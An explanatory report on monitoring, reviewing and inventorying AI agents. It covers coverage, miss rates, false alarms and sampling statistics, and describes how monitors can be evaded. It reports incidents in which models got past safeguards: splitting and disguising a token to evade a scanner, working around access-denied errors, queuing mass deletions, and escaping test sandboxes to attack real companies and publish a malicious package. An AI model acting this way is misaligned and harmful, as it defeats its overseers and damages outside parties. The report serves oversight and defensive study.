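# Production Monitoring, Retrospective Review and the Inventory of Running AI Agents

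## What monitoring, review and an agent inventory are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. The tools may be a command line, a web browser, a payment system or anything else software can operate. An organisation that runs agents can watch them while they work (production monitoring) or examine their stored records later (retrospective review). It may also keep an agent inventory, a maintained record of which agents exist.

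A mid-sized retailer might have two agents. The first is a support agent that answers customers' questions about their orders and can issue small refunds. The IT department approved it, entered it in the inventory and set up a monitor that receives a record of everything it does. The second is a script of about forty lines that an employee in accounts wrote to tidy the folders where supplier invoices arrive. The script describes a folder to a language model, runs the commands the model sends back, and returns the results, repeating this until the model replies that the folder is in order. The employee told nobody about the script, mostly because she didn't think of it as something to report.

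Suppose that on the same day the support agent refunds one order twice and the script deletes a folder of unpaid invoices. The live monitor receives the customer's message, the agent's calls to the payment system and the results. If it works well, it raises an alert about the refund within minutes. It records nothing about the script, which never sends it data. At the end of the quarter, auditors check the refunds in a sample of the support agent's stored conversations against company policy. They may find the double refund if it is in the sample. They would learn of the script only by looking beyond the agents on their list, for instance at an expense claim for access to a model, and even then they might find no record of the commands it ran.

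The inventory lists the support agent, with its owner, location and permissions, but not the script. It doesn't show what either of them did on Tuesday, because other records cover conduct.

### Agents, instances and runs

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that meets three conditions: it reaches a language model, either over a network or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its environment. Canale and Soulis define agents by behaviour so that the definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines. A chatbot that only produces text does not qualify. They point out that software inventories can miss such a script because they pick up installed products and the script has no installer.

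An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, and it may exist only for a single task. On a busy morning, the retailer might have sixty instances of its support agent, each handling one customer and ending when the conversation ends. The inventory holds one entry for all sixty.

A run, which some researchers call a "trajectory", is the recorded sequence of an instance's messages, tool calls and results. An instance can act without leaving a run if nothing records its actions. The support agent writes each run to a log, but the script prints its commands in a terminal window, and they are lost when the employee closes it.

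What counts as a complete inventory depends on whether it lists agents or instances. Computer security has already faced this difficulty with containers, small packages of software that a server can start for one job and then discard. *BOD 23-01*, an October 2022 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), required federal civilian agencies to keep an up-to-date inventory of their networked assets but excluded containers and other "ephemeral" assets. A similar exemption for AI agents would exclude most instances.

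### Monitoring and review

Production monitoring automatically checks what agents do, either as they work or soon after each run, and raises alerts or intervenes. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others use another language model to assess the agent's activity. A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. At the retailer, a blocking monitor could have stopped the second refund, while a non-blocking monitor would have reported it after the money had gone.

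Retrospective review is the examination of stored records after the event. A periodic audit is a review on a fixed schedule, often by people independent of the operators. A look-back starts from an incident or a new suspicion and searches old records for similar cases. For example, the retailer might hear of the double refund on Thursday and then search two years of logs for other orders with two refunds. Review and monitoring may use much the same technique, and one program could read a run a minute after it ends or a year later. They differ in when the records are read and what prompts the reading.

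Judging a monitor requires knowing its coverage, the share of all agent activity that it receives. A coverage figure means little without its unit. Suppose the support agent completes 1,990 tasks a week and the script completes 10. The retailer's monitor then covers 99.5% of tasks, half of the agents, and none of the agents that can run arbitrary commands on a company laptop.

The detection rate is the share of bad events in the monitored activity that the monitor flags. If the support agent makes eight wrong refunds in a month and the monitor flags six, the detection rate is 75%. Folders that the script deletes do not lower this figure, because they are outside the monitored activity. A company could report a high detection rate even if most of its bad events came from agents that the monitor did not cover.

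Detection delay is the time from the start of a bad event to when somebody responsible learns of it. If an alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the detection delay is more than two days, however quickly the software produced the alert.

### The inventory, and agents missing from it

A useful inventory, which some sources call a registry, records who owns each agent, where it runs and what it can access. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among the practitioners it consulted that an inventory is a prerequisite for explaining what agents do. They wanted it to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they are and whether they are active. This is the opinion of people who manage such systems, and it does not show whether companies with an inventory catch more faults than companies without one.

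"Inventory" also has a looser meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-1.6*, describes an AI system inventory as an organised database of artifacts relating to a system or model. It may hold documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of people to contact. The retailer could keep a complete file of this kind on its support agent and still be unable to tell how many agents it runs. To find out, it needs discovery, which means searching for agents through the traces they leave, without relying on their owners to declare them.

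An unregistered agent is a running agent absent from the inventory, whether or not anyone approved it. Many sources speak of "shadow agents", by analogy with "shadow IT", but the criterion for shadow IT is different. Canale and Soulis, drawing on earlier research, define it by the lack of formal approval from the IT department, regardless of whether the technology is on a list.

An agent can be approved but missing from the inventory, or registered but not yet approved. The first would happen if the retailer's IT department approved, by email, a copy of the support agent for the company's Belgian shop and nobody added the copy to the inventory. The second happens by design in the system that *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes for AgentCore, an Amazon platform for agents. Every agent enters the registry as a draft, with its model, tools and owner on record, before anyone has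 evaluated it. Software then tests the draft, compares its scores with preset requirements and submits it for approval, and publication follows. A draft therefore runs, at least under test, before it is approved. The registry's search function returns only published agents, so somebody who counted agents by searching would miss the drafts.

Established practice in computer security only partly separates whether a device is listed from whether it is approved. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes a set of security controls, and Control 1 covers device inventories. Each entry should state whether the device is approved to connect to the network, so a device can be listed without being approved. Yet the control's scoring method treats every device that a scan detects and the inventory lacks as unauthorised. That is a sensible presumption for a security team facing an unknown machine.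 Applied to agents, it would put the Belgian copy and the invoice script in the same class, although the copy needs only an inventory entry and the script needs somebody to decide whether it should run at all.

Listing an agent in the inventory also does not guarantee that it is monitored, because somebody still has to route its activity to the monitor.

### Which agents count as running

Running agents include both those that serve customers and those that AI laboratories run internally. Laboratories run agents in tests before any release, and in training, where a model attempts tasks with tools many times and is adjusted based on the results. An agent in a test can execute commands just as a customer-facing agent can, and if the test environment's isolation fails, it can reach outside systems. "Production" in "production monitoring" therefore has to mean live activity, as opposed to stored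 records, whether or not a customer is involved.

Official usage is narrower. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". Read literally, this definition excludes a laboratory's training and pre-release tests, but it would presumably include an agent that the laboratory's own staff use for daily work.

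Their definition of "monitoring", by contrast, covers any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. By that definition, the retailer's quarterly audit is also monitoring. Participants in the workshops behind the report asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the relationship among their open questions, along with how often monitoring should take place. For agents, timing is a workable way to distinguish the two. Monitoring examines activity during a run or soon after it, while an audit examines the records later.

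Rao and colleagues work or have worked at NIST, most of them in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They began with 23 papers and drafted categories for what people monitor. They also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models, asked each for a classification, and used the answers to revise their draft. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists, and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, academics and independent evaluators. These attendance figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, and the acknowledgements list about 200 outside experts. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the literature, which by then included 87 papers, none later than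 June 2025.

The report describes six categories of monitoring, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure holds up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what its wider effects are. It also gives a long list of difficulties, including AI use that an employer does not know about. The report is good evidence of what practitioners found hard in the spring of 2025, but it does not measure how often monitors fail, and its material predates the agents of 2026. Its quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the workshops.

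### Where the ideas come from

Accountants faced the choice between continuous and periodic checking well before there were AI agents. An audit traditionally reviews a period that has already ended. As companies moved their records into large databases, researchers began to ask whether auditing could keep pace with transactions. *Continuous Process Audit System* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, described a system for auditing large databases continuously, contrasted it with the traditional approach and discussed an implementation.

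The standard reference on continuous monitoring in computer security is a guide for US federal agencies by Dempsey, Johnson and colleagues (2011), *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems*. NIST's *Continuous Monitoring of Information Security* (2011), a bulletin that introduced the guide, defines continuous monitoring as maintaining ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats to support decisions about risk. A footnote explains that "continuous" means often enough to support those decisions, so a weekly check can qualify if nothing that matters to the decision is likely to change within a week. The word is just as ambiguous in debates about AI agents, and readers learn little from a claim that an organisation has continuous oversight unless they know how often it checks.

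The bulletin also lists keeping information on all IT assets among the things that a good monitoring strategy enables an organisation to do. Eleven years later, CISA put the dependence the other way round and called continuous and comprehensive asset visibility a "basic pre-condition" for managing cybersecurity risk. A security team can use an inventory to decide what to monitor, and monitoring can find machines that are missing from the inventory.

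Asset inventories had meanwhile become routine. The CIS Controls began in 2008 as the SANS Top 20, and CIS says it took them over in 2015. Control 1 calls for an inventory because "enterprises cannot defend what they do not know they have." It also calls for a review of the inventory at least twice a year, a daily scan with an active discovery tool, and a weekly process for dealing with unauthorised devices. CISA's directive required federal agencies to run automated discovery every seven days from April 2023 and to track what share of their assets the scans cover.

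These rules cover things with a network address, which limits their use for agents. The invoice script has no address of its own. It runs on a laptop that the retailer issued, so a completely accurate inventory of devices could list the laptop but not the script.

The practice of automatically checking a product throughout its life comes from software development. Rao and colleagues trace it to DevOps, the practice of joining development and operations, which the field was coalescing around by 2008. DevOps teams build automated tests into the early stages of their work and keep monitoring the software once it is in use. MLOps later applied this approach to traditional machine-learning systems, such as those that classify or predict. Rao and colleagues judge that these tools supply only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require. Firms have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps"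 for the automated testing of generative AI.

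## How a production monitor works

After the retailer's support agent issues a second refund, the record of its run has to pass through several steps before anyone can correct the mistake. Software captures what the agent did, links it to a specific agent and owner, and evaluates it using fixed rules or another model. If something looks wrong, the monitor rates its severity, a person reviews it, and the company responds. A failure at any one step can leave the refund undiscovered.

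### Capturing the run and finding its owner

Ordinary security logs contain much less information than the messages, tool calls and results that make up a run. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that such logs mostly show that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. Security staff still have to work out what the user had asked for. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can therefore export its own log of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections that a filter allowed or refused. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent looks up the original request in this log and sends an analysis to the security team.

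Capture can fail unnoticed, because a missing record raises no alert. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors generated the chats. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking and the logging for them, so flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Finding those exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts. These were chats rather than agent runs, but an agent monitor could fail in the same way if one switch controlled both its blocking and its log.

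The next step is to link the run to an agent and to somebody responsible for it. OpenAI requires its staff to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which ties the activity to company accounts. The link to the agent is lost when the agent uses a person's credentials. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that if a clerk's agent logs in with the clerk's password, every later log shows only the clerk. They add that some systems accept whatever name an agent puts in the header of its message, which in effect lets the agent choose its own identity. They propose verifying identity through the network connection itself, using credentials that expire within minutes. Both work at Aurite AI, which is building such a system, and their paper is a design argument without measured results.

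Agents often start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a task. In a subagent's record, the first agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so a task that no person requested can look fully authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial remedy in the company's coding agent. The monitor checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while it can still tell whether the user asked for the work, and checks the subagent's whole history before the subagent returns its results.

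### Judging the run

Fixed rules take little computing power and are predictable. The retailer could write one that flags any order with two refunds, and it would catch the double refund whenever the record includes the order number. Rules work poorly when the meaning of an action depends on what somebody asked for. The same command can delete an unwanted folder or a folder of unpaid invoices. Some monitors therefore apply rules first and send the cases the rules can't settle to a language model.

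In Claude Code's auto mode, rules allow the use of tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches. They also allow edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later in version history. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic describes). The model first gives only a yes-or-no verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

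Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, or about nine of the 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. An employee had refused or a later check had flagged each of the 52 actions, so less obvious cases are probably underrepresented.

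Miss rates also depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a trial of the same mode on tasks that varied in risk and in how much a single action could affect. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the other 111 (20%). BestHub is a weak source for exact figures, and another Claude model labelled the actions, though people checked its labels. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason not to apply a monitor's published miss rate to a different kind of work.

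Developers disagree about how much of the run the judging model should receive. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into approving something, and withholds tool results because an attacker could plant instructions in them. In its tests, adding this material made the monitor worse at spotting overeager actions. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents reads their chain of thought, the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, although researchers worry that changes in training could erode the advantage. Anthropic notes that the two approaches can catch different things. An agent might conceal its reasoning and still take an action that breaks a rule, or it might reveal a bad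 intention in its reasoning while its actions look harmless.

The judging model may also need facts that the run doesn't contain. For example, uploading code to a shared site is routine if the site is private but a leak if it is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding runs to see which ones auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and that the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

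### Grading, human review and response

Sending every flag to a person would soon overwhelm reviewers, so developers grade the flags by severity or filter them again. Each filter can discard a real case. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), a blog's commentary on the company document of the same name, describes a second stage that filters out false positives and leaves about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful acts, but not how many of them get past the later filters to a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 95% of attacks and the filters then discarded a third of those, reviewers would see only about 63% of the attacks.

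Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Habit seems to be part of the problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work with an agent and approve or refuse its commands one at a time. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap may be smaller among engineers protecting their own systems. But the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The artificial setting doesn't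 readily explain that decline, and people who read alerts all day may well show the same decline.

A confirmed alert needs a response, and organisations may not have one ready. One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. The retailer, for example, would have to decide who may suspend the support agent and how quickly the suspension takes effect. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch before every action, so a suspended agent stops at its next step instead of continuing until its credentials expire. That check has to be very fast because every action waits for it.

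### Blocking, alerting during the run, and reading it afterwards

A blocking monitor can prevent an irreversible action. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

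*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI has for Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. A separate model reviews each action Codex proposes to take outside the sandbox and approves or refuses it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

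The same reviewing model refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. But it never examines what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look benign. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, also misled the reviewer into approving commands.

Blocking adds delay and computation to every action the monitor checks. Auto mode uses a small number of extra tokens, the units of text developers charge for, on each tool call. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for them. Oswal and Cadeddu list two further drawbacks of their own design. Each workload needs an extra program running beside it, and when the checking service breaks down, the system refuses every action, so the agents stop. A company could instead let actions through unchecked during an outage.

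Even at a rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors are independent. To limit the disruption, Anthropic returns the refusal to Claude with a reason, and Claude can usually find another route with one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to the user.

Checking actions one at a time can also fail because each step may look acceptable by itself. OpenAI found this when its staff tried out a model built to work alone for long periods. In one run, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so that the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI's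 *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it unfolds. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the test shows the improvement only roughly. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

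Monitoring during a run requires someone to be available. If the monitor pauses an overnight job at two in the morning, the work may sit idle until the user wakes up. Monitoring during a run can also take a lot of computing. A monitor that rereads the entire record after each of 100 steps processes 5,050 steps' worth of text, compared with 100 for a single reading at the end. Reusing earlier computation or checking less often reduces the computing, but with less frequent checks the monitor takes longer to notice a problem.

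Reading runs after they end is the least disruptive option because the agent never waits and a false alarm takes up only the reviewer's time. A company can save more by reading only a sample, but it will then miss most rare events. According to the blog's interpretation of Anthropic's risk report, the monitor inconsistently covered only about 0.02% of one leftover category of traffic. If the sample were random, a bad run in that category would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching the monitor.

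### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems and inspect the code behind safeguards, and in some cases they could try to alter that code. The monitor, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and results. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intentions or with company rules. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor examines each run within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

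This monitor could not stop harmful actions because it reviewed runs only after they had finished. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of an eight-hour run, the monitor might not examine it until eight and a half hours later, and a person would still have to read the alert. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security and could eventually allow checks before an action takes effect.

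By the time of the announcement, the monitor had been running for five months and had examined tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation had triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI said the monitor covered all but less than 0.1% of traffic, though that remainder could still be thousands of runs.

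One alert concerned an agent that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and built it in small steps before settling on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions to the agent had encouraged these workarounds. It changed the wording, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. The alert is perhaps the best evidence that the monitor was useful, since it led to a specific correction.

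OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and some that nobody had reported. GovAI objects that the first claim means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, employees report the ten most blatant, and the monitor flags those ten and twenty of the others. The monitor has then caught everything employees reported but missed 70% of the bad runs.

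A standard statistical method for estimating the size of a hidden population from two overlapping lists does not solve this problem. It multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the number of cases on both. In this example, that gives 30 × 10 ÷ 10 = 30 bad runs, as if the monitor had missed none. The method fails because it assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other, whereas blatant misbehaviour is likely to be on both.

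OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in ordinary use. The monitor caught every case in a separate test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real work in several respects. The absence of alerts at the highest level is therefore weak evidence that no serious misbehaviour occurred.

OpenAI has since introduced checks that happen earlier for some work. It added the blocking reviewer for Codex in April and had the monitor for long runs in place by July. Anthropic made similar changes in August, after its own models had broken into outside systems during tests and OpenAI had disclosed a sandbox escape. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. In its internal cyber evaluations, it now runs a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment,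 ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its monitoring of completed runs to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

GovAI knew of no AI company besides these two that had published information about monitoring its internal agents' runs after they end. It recommends that companies report what share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches a human reviewer, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It notes that these figures are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

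Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so even a well-tested monitor may encounter different behaviour in use. For large-scale public releases, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment to avoid harm and uses monitoring chiefly for visibility, according to its GPT-6 Astra documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

### False alarms and reviewers' time

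When bad runs are rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 1 million runs, of which 10 are bad. The monitor detects 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take one person more than four working weeks.

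The share of alerts that are real depends on how common bad runs are. If 1,000 of the million runs were bad, the same monitor would raise 900 true alerts and 999 false ones, so almost half of its alerts would be real. A monitor that looks precise in a test full of attacks can therefore overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms in ordinary use, where bad runs are much rarer.

A second filter greatly reduces the number of alerts to review. If it removes 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, the reviewer has about 18 alerts left to read, of which eight are real. The overall detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. Companies can reasonably accept that loss because a reviewer can read 18 alerts properly, but they should then report 81% as the detection rate.

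By this measure, OpenAI's monitor produced few moderate alerts. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts is at most one for every 20,000 runs, or about seven a day over the five months, which reviewers can handle. Even if all of them were false, the false-alarm rate for moderate alerts would be at most 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. But a monitor that missed most bad runs would also produce few alerts, so the low number does not show that the monitor is good at detecting them.

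Hiring more reviewers is not always possible. Participants in the NIST workshops named cost and the difficulty of finding qualified staff as barriers to monitoring. Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that people monitoring AI systems live may be unable to keep up with the systems' speed and complexity.

### Privacy

Monitors need access to material that people may prefer to keep private. The retailer's monitor would receive customers' names, addresses and complaints. OpenAI argues that its system limits the intrusion because human reviewers see only the conversations that the monitor flags. False alarms weaken this protection, since about 1,000 of the 1,009 conversations that reviewers opened in the example above would contain no misbehaviour.

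Removing names from logs only partly protects users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could allow an outsider to identify its user. They also cite legal obstacles to sharing logs. The logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing them. Outside auditors may therefore have less information than the company's own staff.

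Privacy rules can also limit what a company learns about its own monitors. When Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it used only accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. It found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval involved serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode may not account for the whole difference, because people who opt in may differ from those who don't, and users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

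Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action that nobody has yet defined and records the names of the action's parameters, but never their values. For an unfamiliar type of payment, the log would show that there was a recipient and an amount, but not who or how much. This is a sensible precaution for unclassified data, but if it were applied to all of the retailer's records, a reviewer could not tell a double refund from refunds on two different orders.

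## How retrospective review works

A reviewer who opens the retailer's records in October can use only what its software saved in July. But unlike a live monitor, the reviewer can look at the whole saved run and ask questions that nobody had thought of when the agent did its work.

### The steps of a review

A review begins with a question and a period. The question should be specific enough to determine which records matter, such as "Did any agent refund the same order twice between January and June?" A broad question like "Is the support agent behaving well?" gives the reviewer little to look for. The period should start when the fault first became possible, for example when the retailer gave the agent access to the payment system, rather than when somebody first noticed a problem.

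The reviewer then lists the systems in scope, which for double refunds means every agent that can issue refunds. The list normally comes from the inventory, so it omits the unregistered Belgian copy of the support agent. That copy will stay out of the review unless the reviewer compares the list with an independent record, such as the payment system's ledger. A refund that appears in the ledger but in none of the listed agents' logged runs came from a person, an agent missing from the list, or a run that nobody logged.

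Next, the reviewer obtains the records and checks that they are complete. An outside supplier may hold some of them and delete them on its own schedule. If the records show no runs for a day, the shop may have been closed or the logging may have failed. The reviewer can usually tell which by comparing the number of runs with the number of customer conversations.

The reviewer can now read a sample of the records or search all of them. A search may be a database query for orders with two refunds, or it may use a language model to read every run. A hit from either kind of search is only a possible problem, since two refunds on one order are correct if the customer returned two items. The reviewer has to work out what happened by comparing the run with the payment ledger and the customer's messages.

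Finally, the reviewer reports the findings and the company corrects the fault. The report should state which systems and dates the reviewer covered and which records were missing. Otherwise a reader can't distinguish "no double refunds" from "no double refunds in the one month we still had logs for". To correct the fault, the company recovers the money and repairs the agent, and it may also add a rule to the live monitor.

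### Audits and look-backs

Periodic audits and look-backs both follow these steps, but for different purposes. An auditor usually wants to know how often something goes wrong, or whether a safeguard works, and can find out from a random sample. The retailer's auditors might read 300 of the quarter's 26,000 support runs to estimate the share with a wrong refund. In a look-back, somebody already knows of one bad case and wants to find all the others, often because each has a victim the company should tell. A sample would miss most of these cases, so a look-back generally needs a search.

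An event outside the company may prompt a retrospective review. OpenAI has described how, in July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That event led both OpenAI and Anthropic to search their older records.

Gaps in the records limit both kinds of review. Suppose the retailer deletes its records of runs after 30 days and audits at the end of each quarter. The auditors can then sample only the final month. Gaps tend to limit a look-back more because a look-back often needs older records. Keeping records longer helps but somewhat reduces customers' privacy.

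An incomplete list of agents is harder to notice than a missing log. Auditors who sample at random from the list will get a statistically sound result for the agents on it, but they can't tell from that result whether other agents exist.

### What a sample can show

Suppose a fraction p of all runs are bad and a reviewer reads n runs, picking them at random. Each run has a chance of 1 − p of being good, so the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one bad run is therefore:

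1 − (1 − p)^n

If one run in 10,000 is bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Reading 30,000 raises the chance to about 95%.

| Runs read | One bad run in 1,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The retailer's audit does poorly by this measure. If the support agent makes eight wrong refunds a month, there are 24 among the quarter's 26,000 runs. Auditors who read 300 of those runs have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one wrong refund.

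When a reviewer finds no bad runs, the same formula gives an upper limit on how common they could be. At 95% confidence, the limit is the rate p at which a sample of n runs would be clean only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 is bad. If the company's agents complete a million runs a year, nearly 1,000 of them could still be bad.

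This bound applies only to the population the reviewer sampled. Three thousand clean runs of the support agent give no information about the invoice script, and a sample from March gives none about a model the retailer adopted in April. The bound also holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad run in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half of them can claim a bound of 6/n at best.

A single fault, such as a wrong network setting, may affect every run in a test environment. A reviewer who picks 30 environments and reads 100 runs from each has read 3,000 runs, but for a fault of this kind the sample amounts to 30 observations. If all 30 environments are clean, the reviewer can conclude only that fewer than about one environment in ten has the fault.

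Reviewers can improve their chances of finding harm by reading more of the runs where it is most likely. The retailer's auditors might read every run with a refund above £200 and 1% of the others. They would then have to report the two groups separately, because reading every large-refund run doesn't tighten the bound for the others.

### Anthropic's search of its evaluation runs

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. In these tests, Claude tries to break into machines the testers have set up and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the first day of the search, reviewers found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. Anthropic notified the affected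 organisations on 27 July and published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July.

In all three incidents, Claude had no internet access according to its prompt, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

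The earliest incidents dated from April, so roughly three months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of them. The search took a day. Anthropic already had the transcripts, and it acknowledges that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped to expose the problem sooner. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the activity, so it could not have relied on the victims to raise the alarm.

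Sampling would have been a poor way to find these incidents. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same company. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of the six. Even a sample of one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of including any of them, and about a 1 in 290 chance of catching all three incidents.

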